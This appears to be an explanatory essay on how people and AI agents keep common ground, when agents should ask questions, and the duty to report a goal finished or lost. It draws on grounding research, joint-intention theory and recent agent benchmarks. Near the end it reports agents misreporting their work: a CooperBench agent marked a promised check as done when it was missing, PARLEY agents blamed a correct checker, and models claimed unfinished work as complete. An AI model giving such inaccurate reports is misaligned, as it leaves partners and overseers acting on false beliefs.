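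Reading the page once is enough for most decisions, but a partner needs more confidence when a mistake would lose more. The confidence needed is the possible loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. With a gain of 1, if a mistaken booking would lose 99 rather than 4, the agent needs to be 99% confident instead of 80%, and it should wait for Mira's answer before paying. The agent can also reduce the possible loss. If a refundable hold on Friday's room would lose only 0.5, the agent needs to be 33% confident, so it can place the hold now and ask her afterwards. An agent that asked for confirmation before every step would take up her time for little benefit, and she might stop reading its questions.

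It is harder for an agent to notice that it has lost something. Halpern and Moses point out that a processor whose knowledge depends only on its current state can't distinguish between two histories that lead to that state. Compaction can have this effect, because a summary that leaves out Mira's spending limit may be identical to the summary of a conversation in which she never set one. Nothing in the summary would prompt the agent to ask about a limit, while Mira carries on as if the agent knew about it.

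So the agent needs a way to detect the loss that doesn't depend on the summary. Mira's software could number her instructions on the shared page and have the agent check before each payment that it still has all of them. If the page lists fourteen and the agent has thirteen, it can reread the page before it pays anyone, without having to guess what the missing instruction was about.

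## Keeping common ground while the work goes on

With a numbered list, the agent can tell that it has lost an instruction, but not that it has misunderstood one it still has. To catch misunderstandings, Mira and the agent have to keep checking their common ground, which is what they believe they both know and have agreed on at a given point in the work. "Grounding" is psychologists' term for the signals, questions and repairs that partners use to establish that one has understood the other.

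### A vegan option on Friday

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that contributing to a conversation requires one person to present a remark and the other to give evidence of having understood it. The remark joins their common ground once both believe that the listener has understood it "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". This is a much lower standard than common knowledge, and it varies with the purpose. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, but few people would repeat gossip that carefully.

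People look for positive evidence that they were understood, because a listener who doesn't complain may not have noticed the remark, or may have heard the words and missed the point. The evidence may be an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", or signs that the listener is still paying attention. Often the best evidence is a next turn that makes sense only if the listener understood. An answer shows that the question was understood, and the conversation moves on without the endless confirmations that trapped the two generals.

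Suppose Mira writes to the agent, "Move lunch to Friday, and we'll need a vegan option." If the agent replies "Understood", she learns very little from this acknowledgement, since a language model can produce it however it has interpreted her message. Suppose it instead seeks clarification by asking whether she wants one vegan meal or a vegan choice for everyone, and Mira answers that five guests are vegan. The agent then writes that it will order 35 ordinary lunches and 5 vegan ones for noon on Friday. Mira notices the word "noon" and makes a repair by replying that the morning session now ends at one. The agent had no doubts about the time and would never have asked, so she could correct it only because it told her what it was about to do.

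Mira could have avoided all this by writing a perfect instruction, but that might have taken her longer than sending a rough one and answering a question. Clark and Brennan think that partners minimise their joint effort, meaning everything both of them do until they accept that the listener has understood. Davies (2006) tested this idea on coded dialogues and found more support for the view that each speaker minimises their own effort. If Davies is right, Mira leaves out the number of vegans because that is easier for her, so the agent shouldn't assume that what she left out doesn't matter.

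The easiest way to check also depends on the medium. Face to face, a correction takes a second. By email it may take a day, so people revise more before they send. Mira's exchanges with the agent can be like either. While she is at her desk, she can answer a question in a few seconds, but if she has gone to bed, the question can hold up the work until morning.

### Building with a partner out of sight

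Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, measured what happens when partners can't check on each other. One student directed another in building ten models, each made of six to eight large Lego blocks, and only the director could see the finished model. In 14 pairs the director could also see the builder's blocks. In another 14, a low barrier hid the blocks. Ten more directors recorded their instructions on tape, and ten builders followed the recordings later, pausing and rewinding as often as they liked.

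| Per model | Blocks in view | Blocks hidden | Taped instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 90 seconds | 194 seconds | 274 seconds to record, 245 to build |
| Average words spoken | 213 | 450 | – |
| Models with an error | 4% | 5% | 39% |

Pairs with the barrier made up for it by talking. On the one model timed in detail, they spent 21% of their time checking blocks that were already in the right place, compared with 5% for pairs without a barrier. When the director could see, the builder often just held a block over the spot where it seemed to belong. Directors generally responded within a second, sometimes breaking off mid-sentence to say yes. Whether the partners could see each other's faces made no measurable difference.

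The taped directors had time to prepare and still gave poor instructions. One builder got all ten models wrong, and a second builder given the same recording got nine wrong. The taped pairs had lost both sight of the work and the chance to talk, so we can't tell from their errors alone what effect each loss had. But the pairs with the barrier, who had also lost sight of the work but could still talk, made few errors, so talking must have prevented most of the mistakes. A long prompt that Mira writes before leaving an agent to work overnight is a lot like the tape, unless the agent can stop and ask her questions.

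An agent can also do something like holding a block in the air, for instance by showing Mira the caterer's order form filled in but not sent. This may not work as well as sitting beside her. Gergle et al. (2004) note in *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* that people working side by side consistently do better than people using communication tools, but that results are mixed when the shared view comes through video.

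An agent could show far more than an order form, including everything it is doing and why. Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, distinguish between displaying an agent's current state, its reasons and its planned actions. They recommend showing reasons and plans while people are planning or uncertain, and only brief signals during fast work, because extra detail becomes distracting once people know enough to judge how far to trust the agent. Their framework draws mostly on research on robots and vehicles, and they did not test it experimentally. For the workshop, planned actions seem most useful to display, since Mira can correct them before the agent carries them out.

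### How often language models ask

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 300 human conversations in which one person was teaching, comforting or persuading another. At each of that person's turns, they had GPT-3.5 write the message instead. Its messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. In the comforting and persuading conversations, it never asked for clarification.

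The team partly blames preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers that raters like best, but the team's own figures are mixed. In the comforting conversations, the Mistral model asked follow-up questions in 20% of its messages without this training and 16% with it, but its acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) examined logs of real conversations with OpenAI models. The models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users clarified in 6% of theirs. In another set of conversations, a person playing the assistant also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns. The tasks were different, but 2% may be an ordinary rate for an assistant.

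The corrections are better evidence of a problem. Users repaired a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with a model, compared with 3% when a person was playing the assistant. The models also gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the people playing assistants. Misunderstandings tended to recur, too. In one set of logs, 12% of conversations opened with a message that signalled a misunderstanding, and after such a message, the next one also signalled a misunderstanding 30% of the time. Some requests are difficult, though, so the first misunderstanding may not have caused the second.

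Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from 1,740 opening requests. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from choosing at random. They got 96% right when no question was needed and 2% right when one was. The test is rather harsh, since it counts a question as the correct reply to "What causes tailbone pain?", when many people would prefer a list of causes. A small Llama model scored 54% when a second model predicted which requests would cause trouble and prompted it to ask.

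Work from 2026 suggests that the problem persists, though training can reduce it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a benchmark in which ten models asked too few questions, and fewer still as the dialogue went on. It cites another in which agents tended to invent missing details when they used tools. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes 285 long tasks with missing information, on which models differed widely in how they asked questions.

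Telling a model to ask more often doesn't seem to be enough. In experiments reported in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models guided only by a prompt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. The researchers therefore used separate rewards to teach a model when to ask and how to ask. The first reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous. The second depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer, according to a fixed reference model, so a question that leads to a useless reply earns nothing.

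*CLEAT* (October 2026) reports a trained agent that asked a question before answering 85.6% of vague instructions. When the test also included clear instructions, the agent made the right decision about whether to ask 84% of the time. Other methods that asked about as often differed considerably in how often they made the right decision, so the number of questions an agent asks is a poor guide to whether it asks them at the right time. The vague instructions came at the start of a task, but Mira's trouble comes in the middle, where models asked least in the benchmark that *AgentAbstain* cites.

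### Half a puzzle each

*PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) tested two copies of GPT-4o on four puzzles that neither could solve alone. In the first, one agent saw a row of four abstract symbols and had to describe them so that the other could pick them out. In the second, one agent saw a map and directed the other, which could move but couldn't see the obstacles. In the third, the agents compared two versions of a scene. In the fourth, they filled in a grid on which one could place only crosses and the other only noughts.

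The agents solved 60.5% of 400 puzzles within the limit of 30 turns. They did best on the scenes (80%) and worst on the symbols (34%), which most resemble the hidden Lego blocks. Many of their failures had more to do with taking in a correction than with describing things. In one conversation, a checking tool reported that the grid still had a mistake, and both agents declared the grid perfect and blamed the tool. Agents failed to use such feedback in 78.5% of the unsuccessful conversations and 21.5% of the successful ones. Vague or redundant messages were also more common in unsuccessful conversations (62.7%) than in successful ones (42.1%).

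Conversations still going at turn 12 had a 37% chance of success, and those still going at turn 20 had a 19% chance. Hernandez and Wilson conclude that agents need to establish common ground early. That may be good advice, but these figures don't show it, because the conversations about easy puzzles had already ended and a pair at turn 20 had only ten turns left.

In a further 200 conversations, the researchers gave both agents six added instructions, including to treat their first interpretation as a hypothesis, never to resubmit a failed answer, and to confirm that they understood each other before going on. Success rose to 70.5%, but it isn't clear which instructions helped because they were all added at once. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI's current models are far more capable, so the success rates are weak evidence about agents people use now. GPT-4o also labelled the failures.

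### Friction in 250,000 conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a much more recent study of people working with a model. The Stanford team studied 249,834 conversations with Claude on its website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. Anthropic supplied the data. To protect users' privacy, an automated tool read the conversations and gave the researchers only grouped results.

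The researchers define friction as any event in a conversation that impedes or slows a user's progress towards their goal. The tool found moments of "friction, breakdown, difficulty, or misalignment", including misunderstandings, wrong outputs, failed attempts and "clarification loops", in 49.7% of conversations. That figure can include conversations where the user and Claude solved the problem and ended up with something better, so it isn't a failure rate.

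The tool traced 19.4% of these cases to the user, nearly always because the user left something out of the request. It traced 38.6% to the model, mostly because Claude couldn't do what the user wanted or made something up. In the remaining 42.0%, Claude misinterpreted a request because it was incomplete. Incomplete requests therefore contributed to the friction in about 61% of these conversations, and in many of those a question at the start might have helped.

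In nearly half of the conversations with friction, users responded with a repair, such as correcting Claude or supplying what was missing. In another 22.3% they rephrased the request. Repairs led to a productive outcome 61.8% of the time, and questions that probed for the misunderstanding did so 67.1% of the time. Some more specific responses did better still:

- **Challenging Claude's reasoning:** 81.5% productive
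- **Asking for something simpler:** 80.3%
- **Correcting a factual error:** 76.8%

Rephrasing was less reliable. Rewording a request was unproductive in 19.8% of cases, and changing it after removing an image was unproductive in 40.4%. One likely reason is that rewording a request doesn't show what was wrong with the last answer, so the model has to infer what to change. But people choose their responses to suit the problem. A user can correct a factual error only if she already knows the right answer, and knowing it makes the problem easier to solve. The figures therefore don't prove that people who rephrased would have done better with a correction.

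The labels are also less certain than the size of the study suggests. The researchers refined each of the tool's questions on ten public conversations until its answers agreed with theirs on all ten, but they couldn't check its labels against the Claude conversations. The study also leaves out Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. An agent may act on a misunderstanding many times before anyone notices, whereas a chat user sees each answer before acting on it.

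Still, one of its findings fits Clark and Brennan's account well. Conversations about tasks with trivial consequences averaged 6.5 turns, and those about high-stakes tasks such as legal filings averaged 12.4. High-stakes tasks may simply be longer, but the account also implies that people should check more when a misunderstanding could do more damage.

### When to ask

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent should ask a question only when it expects the answer to clarify the user's goal and improve what it does next. Suppose the agent sees a 10% chance that it has misunderstood the lunch order, and a wrong order would cost $300. A question certain to settle the matter saves $30 on average, so it is worth asking unless interrupting Mira costs more than that. A vague question that would reveal the mistake only half the time saves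 $15. If the agent has the same 10% doubt about the colour of the name badges, which cost $10 to reprint, even a question certain to settle it saves only $1, so the agent should pick a colour and tell her.

It is hard to decide how much an interruption should count against asking a question. An agent can clearly ask too many. When Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to do more grounding in the comforting conversations, it asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, compared with 28% for people. Some benchmarks take this into account, such as one described in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* that penalises agents both for needless questions and for failing to ask when they should. But such a penalty doesn't measure how much of a person's time and patience a question takes.

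The Lego experiment comes closer to measuring both sides, at least between people. Pairs who couldn't see the blocks spent about a fifth of their time checking and got 95% of the models right. Pairs who could see the blocks were just as accurate and hardly needed to ask. The taped pairs, who couldn't check at all, got 61% right. So an agent may be able to ask less without guessing more, provided Mira can see what it is about to do and actually looks. If she is asleep when it gets to the lunch order, it can fill in the form, mark "noon" as its own assumption, and wait to send it until she has read it.

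## The duty to tell a partner when a goal is finished or lost

An unsent lunch order can wait until Mira wakes up. Telling her is more urgent if the venue lets Friday's room to someone else overnight, because she plans to print the room's name on 40 invitations first thing in the morning. In 1990, computer scientists showed that a duty to tell a partner such news follows from a suitable definition of being committed to a goal together. They began with what it takes for one agent to be committed alone.

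### One agent's goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, asked when an agent may drop a goal, partly to give engineers a specification for artificial agents. Their answer was the persistent goal. In the version that Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) give in *On Acting Together*, agent x has the persistent goal p, for the reason q, when:

PGoal(x, p, q) = Bel(x, ¬p) ∧ Goal(x, ◇p) ∧ Until [Bel(x, p) ∨ Bel(x, □¬p) ∨ Bel(x, ¬q)] Goal(x, ◇p)

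In words, x believes that p is false now (¬p) and wants p to become true at some point (◇p). x keeps this goal until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true (□¬p), or that q, the reason for the goal, no longer holds.

Suppose an agent is trying to book the Garden Room for a group's workshop on Friday. It keeps trying until it believes the group has the room, can't get it, or no longer needs it for that day. It doesn't give up just because the booking site is slow. In this theory, an agent intends an action if it has the persistent goal of doing it while believing throughout that it is doing it, so an agent that booked the room by clicking the wrong button would not have booked it intentionally.

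An agent working alone can easily tell when to stop. If it believes the room is gone, it knows that it believes this and can drop the goal. Two partners can't rely on introspection in this way, because one may know something the other doesn't.

### Two drivers who lose each other

Levesque and colleagues illustrate the problem with a convoy. The plan is for A to drive ahead and lead B home until B recognises the way. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. Then A realises that he doesn't know where B lives. He can't lead B there, so he gives up the goal, and nothing in his commitment stops him from speeding off. Or B might recognise a street, consider the goal achieved, and pull over to admire the view while A wonders what has happened to him.

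More considerate drivers would still have trouble. If A makes an unexpected turn, B may conclude that A is lost and make other plans. If B stops because his engine is overheating, A may think that B now knows the way, and drive on. Even if A would stop for him, B may not realise this and may be afraid to pull over. The possibility of a private discovery is enough to break up the convoy, even when neither driver has made one.

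Treating the pair as a single agent and replacing "believes" with "mutually believe" throughout the definition does not solve the problem. The partners would then have to keep the goal until they mutually believed that it was achieved, impossible or no longer needed. But if A privately learns that the goal is impossible, he has to drop it at once, before they mutually believe this. The definition would then imply that the pair had never been jointly committed. Letting both partners stop as soon as they no longer mutually believe that the goal is possible also fails, because any doubt about the other driver would then end the agreement.

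### What survives the loss of the room

The solution is to expect slightly less of each partner. Partner x has a *weak goal* p towards partner y if one of three things is true:

- x doesn't believe p is true yet, and wants it to be: ¬Bel(x, p) ∧ Goal(x, ◇p)
- x believes p is true, and wants this to be mutually believed: Bel(x, p) ∧ Goal(x, ◇MB(x, y, p))
- x believes p is impossible, and wants this to be mutually believed: Bel(x, □¬p) ∧ Goal(x, ◇MB(x, y, □¬p))

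MB stands for mutual belief, which has the same endless levels as common knowledge but may be false. The partners have a *joint persistent goal* when:

JPG(x, y, p, q) = MB(x, y, ¬p) ∧ MG(x, y, p) ∧ Until [MB(x, y, p) ∨ MB(x, y, □¬p) ∨ MB(x, y, ¬q)] WMG(x, y, p)

Two partners who share a goal p mutually believe that p is false and that they both want it to become true (a mutual goal). Until they mutually believe that p is achieved, impossible or no longer needed, they mutually believe that each has p at least as a weak goal (a weak mutual goal). Cohen and Levesque (1991) developed the same theory in *Teamwork*.

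The duty to tell a partner follows from the last clause. Suppose Mira and the agent have the joint persistent goal of getting the Garden Room, and the venue tells the agent that someone else has it.

1. The agent now believes p is impossible. The theory doesn't allow an agent to want what it believes impossible, so it drops the goal of getting the room, and the joint persistent goal ends.
2. Mira doesn't know about the loss, so there is no mutual belief that p is impossible. The agent must therefore still have p as a weak goal.
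3. It no longer wants p and doesn't believe p is true, which excludes the first two kinds of weak goal. Only the third is left, so the agent must want the loss to be mutually believed.
4. The same reasoning applies until there is mutual belief. Making the loss mutually believed is therefore a persistent goal of its own, provided that the agent doesn't change its mind about the loss.

| Moment | The agent believes | Mira believes | What they pursue |
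|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | They can get the room | They can get the room | Both pursue the room |
| The venue refuses | The room is gone, and Mira doesn't know | They can get the room | The agent: making the loss mutually believed. Mira: the room |
| The agent writes to Mira | The room is gone, and Mira may not know | They can get the room | As before |
| Mira reads the message | The room is gone, and Mira may not know | The room is gone, and the agent may not know that she knows | Both: making the loss mutually believed |
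| The agent reads her reply | The room is gone, and Mira knows | The room is gone, and the agent knows | Nothing more about this room |

In the fourth row, Mira also has a duty to acknowledge the message once she has read it. Otherwise, the agent will have reason to keep writing. In the last row, she strictly can't be sure that her reply arrived, for the same reason that the two generals couldn't be sure their messages had. But the theory assumes that partners can always reach mutual belief eventually.

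If Mira and the agent also have the workshop as a joint persistent goal, they are still committed to it after losing the room. They now need another room, and they can start looking as soon as they both know the first one is gone.

The same argument applies to success, so an agent that has booked the room must establish the mutual belief that it is booked. Levesque and colleagues suggest that this is why contracts normally specify something one party can show the other, and why it would be odd to hire someone merely to think about a subject.

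In return, Mira must keep doing her part until she learns something about the room itself, even if the agent has been quiet for an hour. This may waste some of her time, but she can count on the agent to tell her if her efforts are pointless. If each partner stopped whenever the other might have stopped, they would rarely finish anything difficult.

The 1990 definition doesn't cover the case where one partner privately discovers that q is false. If the agent alone learns that the workshop has moved to Saturday, q is false, but p is neither achieved nor impossible, so the agent would have to keep pursuing Friday's room until Mira knew too. Later versions add a fourth kind of weak goal, which lets an agent stop pursuing something it has found to be irrelevant, so that it only has to tell its partner. This is better for Mira, because the agent might otherwise spend her deposit before she finds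 out.

### Dinner with Kate and Dan

Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, explain teamwork in terms of plans. For example, Kate and Dan are making dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together. They have a SharedPlan when they agree on at least part of a recipe for the dinner, each intends that they make the dinner and that the other succeeds, and they have individual or shared plans for the parts.

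This account distinguishes *intending to* do something from *intending that* something happen. Kate intends to make the appetizer, so she must believe that she can. She also intends that Dan's lasagna turn out well, but she doesn't need to know how to make lasagna for that. This intention commits her to help where she can, and not to take the only large pan when he needs it. An earlier version of the theory, by Grosz and Candace Sidner, did not include this commitment to a partner's success.

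People can also have a SharedPlan before they have worked everything out. Kate may have settled on mushroom puffs without having chosen a recipe, and she and Dan may start cooking before they know what the dessert will be. Dan needs to know only that Kate has a way to make her dish, but they both need to know how they will make the dessert. Similarly, Mira doesn't need to know which booking site the agent uses, but they both need to know the budget.

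Kate and Dan may also pay someone else to make the dessert. The caterer has this role in the workshop, and some people would probably prefer their AI agent to have it too. But a contractor who intends only to deliver a dessert has less reason to tell them that the lasagna is burning.

The two theories give different reasons for telling Mira about the room. With a joint persistent goal, the agent owes her the news because they no longer agree about the status of something they were pursuing together. With a SharedPlan, the agent tells her because it intends that she send correct invitations and realises she can't without the news. This requires the agent to work out how she will use the news, which takes more reasoning and can go wrong, but it has no reason to send her news that would make no difference.

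### Helicopters left waiting

Milind Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) describes failures among simulated helicopter pilots he was building for military training, when each pilot relied only on prewritten instructions to coordinate with the others. A commander finished fighting and flew home alone, leaving its company on the battlefield. One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the rest, so they planned a long detour around it. In another run, the company stopped while a scout flew ahead. The scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report.

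Tambe's group first added an instruction for each failure, but new failures kept appearing. Tambe then wrote STEAM, a set of 283 general rules based on joint persistent goals, with some ideas from SharedPlans. Under these rules, a pilot that learns a team activity is finished, impossible or irrelevant must add this to the team's shared beliefs before ending the activity, usually by sending a radio message. The message includes whatever the others need for the next step, such as the position of a tank they now have to avoid.

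This would have stopped the commander from leaving without telling anyone, but it would not have helped the company whose scout crashed, because a pilot that has crashed can't report it. STEAM therefore also records which activities depend on whose contribution, and teammates watch for signs that someone can no longer contribute. If they see the scout go down, they can look for a replacement, or go home if there is none. An AI agent whose program has stopped can't notify anyone either, so Mira needs something outside the agent, such as an alert when it hasn't checked in for an hour.

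Radio messages also have a cost, especially near an enemy. Let τ be the probability that teammates don't already know a fact, C_mt the cost of the miscoordination that would follow if they didn't, and C_c the cost of a message. Staying silent has an expected cost of τ × C_mt, so a pilot sends the message only if:

τ × C_mt > C_c

In clear weather, a pilot doesn't announce that it has reached a point on the route, because the others can see this and little depends on it. It does announce enemy tanks, even though the others have probably seen them too, because the consequences would be serious if they hadn't.

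Suppose there is a 30% chance that Mira hasn't seen the venue's email, and that reprinting the invitations would cost $200. Silence then costs $60 on average, so the agent should write to her even if the interruption costs her $5.

The agent may also be unsure whether the room is gone. STEAM handles this with a probability δ that the news is true and a cost C_n for a false alarm. A pilot then announces the end of an activity only if δ × τ × C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) × C_n. If the booking page is wrong half the time and a false alarm would cost Mira $80, the left side is $30 and the right side is $45, so the agent shouldn't announce that the room is lost. However, STEAM has another kind of message for when the team's goal is only threatened, and that message causes no false alarm. The agent can write that the room may be gone and that it is checking.

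Tambe compared the STEAM team with a cautious team that always communicated and a reckless team that communicated only when the stakes were high. In a mission with four helicopters, the cautious team succeeded under all six sets of conditions. The STEAM team also completed the mission, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position. In a different mission, escorting transport helicopters, the reckless team succeeded with one or two messages. When Tambe made the transports late, the reckless team failed, while the STEAM team still succeeded.

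Tambe designed these few scenarios to test his own system, and the developers rated the costs as "low", "medium" or "high". Still, the reckless team's silence in the escort mission did no harm until the transports ran late, much as Searle's strangers could be mistaken for dancers until the rain stopped.

STEAM's rules also transferred well between tasks, but only where agents could see what their teammates were doing. The transport pilots reused all 283 rules. Simulated football players reused 110, partly because they often couldn't tell when a teammate had failed to complete a pass.

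### Finding faults in a power network

In *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments*, Jennings (1992) measured what happens when partners don't pass on bad news. He used a simulation based on a real control system for electricity lines in northern Spain. One program monitored the network, a second worked out which area had lost power, and a third diagnosed the fault. In an earlier version, programs had continued to work on problems that another program had already identified as obsolete.

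Jennings built three versions of the team. The "responsible" programs agreed on a joint plan and told each other when it ran into trouble. The "selfish" programs also agreed on a plan, but a program that discovered a problem stopped work without telling the others. The "implicit" programs made no joint plan, though each sent the others results that it had identified as relevant to them.

He then introduced problems and measured wasted effort as the number of processing cycles between when a problem arose and when each program stopped its share of the work. The whole diagnosis took 68 cycles. On average over 100 runs at each level of risk, the responsible team wasted the least effort and the selfish team the most. The responsible team's advantage grew as problems became more likely.

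The selfish team's result is unsurprising, since Jennings designed it to keep quiet. The implicit team is a fairer comparison, and it did just as well as the responsible one on some problems. When the monitoring program found that there was no fault, it sent this out as an ordinary result, and the others stopped. But when the diagnosing program found that it lacked the data for a diagnosis, it had no result to send, so it just stopped. The monitoring program would have waited forever for the diagnosis if Jennings hadn't imposed a limit of 80 cycles.

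An AI agent could easily have the same gap. It might send Mira every quote it receives but not tell her when it has run out of venues to ask, because it then has no quote to send.

Notice of a delay also helped. In another set of runs, Jennings gave the programs extra work that made them late for each other. The responsible programs announced the delay, and their partners did other jobs in the meantime, while the implicit programs sat idle.

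The responsible team started later because it had to agree on a plan first. When messages took one cycle to arrive, it began the diagnosis at cycle 19, while the implicit team's first program began at cycle 7. When messages took 15 cycles, it began at cycle 131, so it spent much longer agreeing on the plan than the diagnosis would take. Jennings's measure of wasted effort doesn't include this delay. For a quick job, it may be better to skip the joint plan and keep only the rule about reporting failure.

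### What the rule leaves out

Levesque and colleagues assume that an agent that believes a goal is impossible never changes its mind. In practice, a good reason to tell a partner is that she may be able to correct the agent. Mira might answer that the venue always holds back a second room, or that the agent has been looking at the wrong Friday. Language models also sometimes report work as complete when it isn't, so if the agent only says that the room is booked, it may create a false mutual belief. In keeping with the point about contracts, the agent should also send the venue's confirmation.

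The theory also takes the goal as given. It specifies what partners owe each other once they are jointly committed to p, but not how they settle on p or discover that they have understood it differently. In STEAM, a leader chooses p. If the agent thinks p is "an event for 40 people" and Mira thinks it is "an event with this speaker", the agent might not report the loss of the speaker, because it would still think p was achievable. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026), which treats plans as a form of joint commitment and cites this literature, likewise warns that writing a goal down doesn't ensure that people and agents interpret it compatibly or that it stays current.

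Under the strict definition, an agent must tell its partner that a goal is finished or lost even when the partner has no use for the news. Suppose Mira and the agent had hoped for the caterer's early-booking discount, and it expires. Mira would order the same lunch anyway, but the agent must still have the goal of making the loss mutually believed. Tambe's rule would let it stay silent, because nothing goes wrong if she doesn't know. But the definition requires only that goal and doesn't say when to pursue it, so a line in a weekly summary would satisfy both the definition and Tambe's rule.

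*A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (2026) describes three friends who have agreed to go to a party, one of whom drops out by not answering the group chat. In the paper's formal model, she has violated the joint commitment, but the other two remain committed to each other. This is useful for larger teams because the 1990 theory covers only two agents, whose joint goal ends when either gives it up.

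For an agent built on a language model, the harder problem is remembering that it has to tell its partner. STEAM's pilots kept the goal of telling their team because their program stored it until they had done so. A language model may learn at midnight that the room is gone, start looking for another, and have its history compacted into a summary at two. If the summary includes "find a room for Friday" but not that Mira hasn't heard about the first one, the agent no longer has any reason to tell her. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies the older theories of commitment to language-model agents that promise what they can't deliver. Among other things, it examines whether an agent has written anything to the memory it carries forward.

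Software could also keep the record outside the model. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026) proposes treating intentions as shared objects that a system registers, monitors and retires while its agents are running. For the workshop, such a system could hold the entry "Garden Room lost, Mira not yet told", show it to the agent each time the agent resumed work, and close it only when Mira replied.

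## Whether AI agents keep their commitments to each other

An entry such as "Garden Room lost, Mira not yet told" can remind an agent of something it should do for a partner, but the agent still has to do it. Some of the best evidence on whether agents keep their promises comes from pairs of agents that write software together, because researchers can read the promises in their messages and check the code for the results.

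### Two features, one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. Each task gives two agents different features to add to the same code. One program can contain both features, but the researchers' own solutions for the two conflict in 77.3% of tasks, so agents that ignore each other are likely to write conflicting code. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines.

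Each agent knows only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code. It can't see its partner's copy, but it can send messages, which appear in the partner's next prompt. When both agents have finished, software merges their changes, resolves trivial conflicts and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if both sets of tests pass. For comparison, a single agent adds both features.

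| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Khatua and colleagues report that the leading pairs succeed about 25% of the time, roughly half the solo rate, though their counts give the pairs a slightly better result. The single agent also has an advantage that has little to do with teamwork, since it can run the whole program before it submits anything, while neither member of a pair ever sees the two features together. They contrast their result with human teams, which usually gain from an extra member, but they didn't test human programmers under the same restrictions.

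Larger groups succeeded less often. On 46 tasks that were evidently easier than most, pairs succeeded 68.6% of the time, groups of three 46.5% and groups of four 30.0%. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, some decline was inevitable, because more features had to work. But if the features had failed independently at the same rate as in pairs, groups of three would have succeeded about 57% of the time and groups of four about 47%, so adding agents seems to have caused further failures.

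The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, with surprisingly little benefit. When GPT-5 agents could message each other, the share of pairs that succeeded after an ordinary merge rose from 13.9% to 20.4%. But once software had resolved the remaining conflicts, 27.9% of pairs succeeded with or without messaging, because the messages had mostly prevented conflicts that the software could fix anyway.

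Agents were fairly good at agreeing where each would edit. Pairs that began with a plan clashed in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the others. They were worse at agreeing what the code should do. In one task, both agents had to change a function that sorts a list into groups, such as users by city. One was adding an option, meant to be off by default, to treat "CA" and "ca" as different cities. The other was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. The second agent then reported that the first one's option was on by default, and neither caught the mistake.

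### The missing bypass check

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a cause. In 42%, an agent had wrong expectations of its partner. It had received a clear account of the partner's work but acted as if the partner weren't doing it. In 26%, communication broke down, as when one agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer. In the remaining 32%, an agent broke a commitment.

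In one of these, an agent promised its partner, "I will add bypass check at lines 100–104, happens FIRST in get()". A bypass check is a short test that lets a program skip a function's usual work. The agent later reported the check as done, with a tick beside it, and its partner relied on that report. When the software merged their work, the check wasn't there.

The partner couldn't have known, because it had no access to the other agent's copy and the message contained no code. The instructions may have made this worse. They required each agent to send a final summary of what it had implemented but didn't ask for proof, so an agent could comply and still leave its partner with a false belief.

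The agent may have kept its word and written the missing code, though, because a merge can delete finished work. In another run, an agent rewrote a section where its partner had added new functions, and the merge dropped those functions without reporting a conflict. Pasting the finished lines into a message would have shown whether the agent had written the check, but only a test of the merged program would have caught its removal by the merge.

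The 32% figure represents 16 runs, including cases where the agents never set up an agreement that either could verify. The researchers chose only failed runs, so the figure also doesn't measure how often agents break their promises. Some pairs may have succeeded despite a broken promise that didn't matter.

### What Relic changes

CooperBench's first results are for models from 2025, and later agents have done much better. In reference runs with GPT-5.5, two equal partners who could share code as well as messages solved 50.5% of the 652 pairs of features. One agent working alone solved 55.5%, and a lead agent with a helper solved 61.8%. The gap between equal partners and a single agent had shrunk from about 20 percentage points to 5, although both the model and the working conditions had changed.

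Sharing code brought new problems. In a follow-up from May, CooperBench (2026) describes partners that copied from each other until both submitted the same changes, which contained one feature but had lost the other. In teams with a lead, the agents' changes clashed 79% of the time, but the lead usually managed to combine them into a version that passed. Of these teams' remaining failures, 87% happened because the lead combined the changes incompletely or incorrectly.

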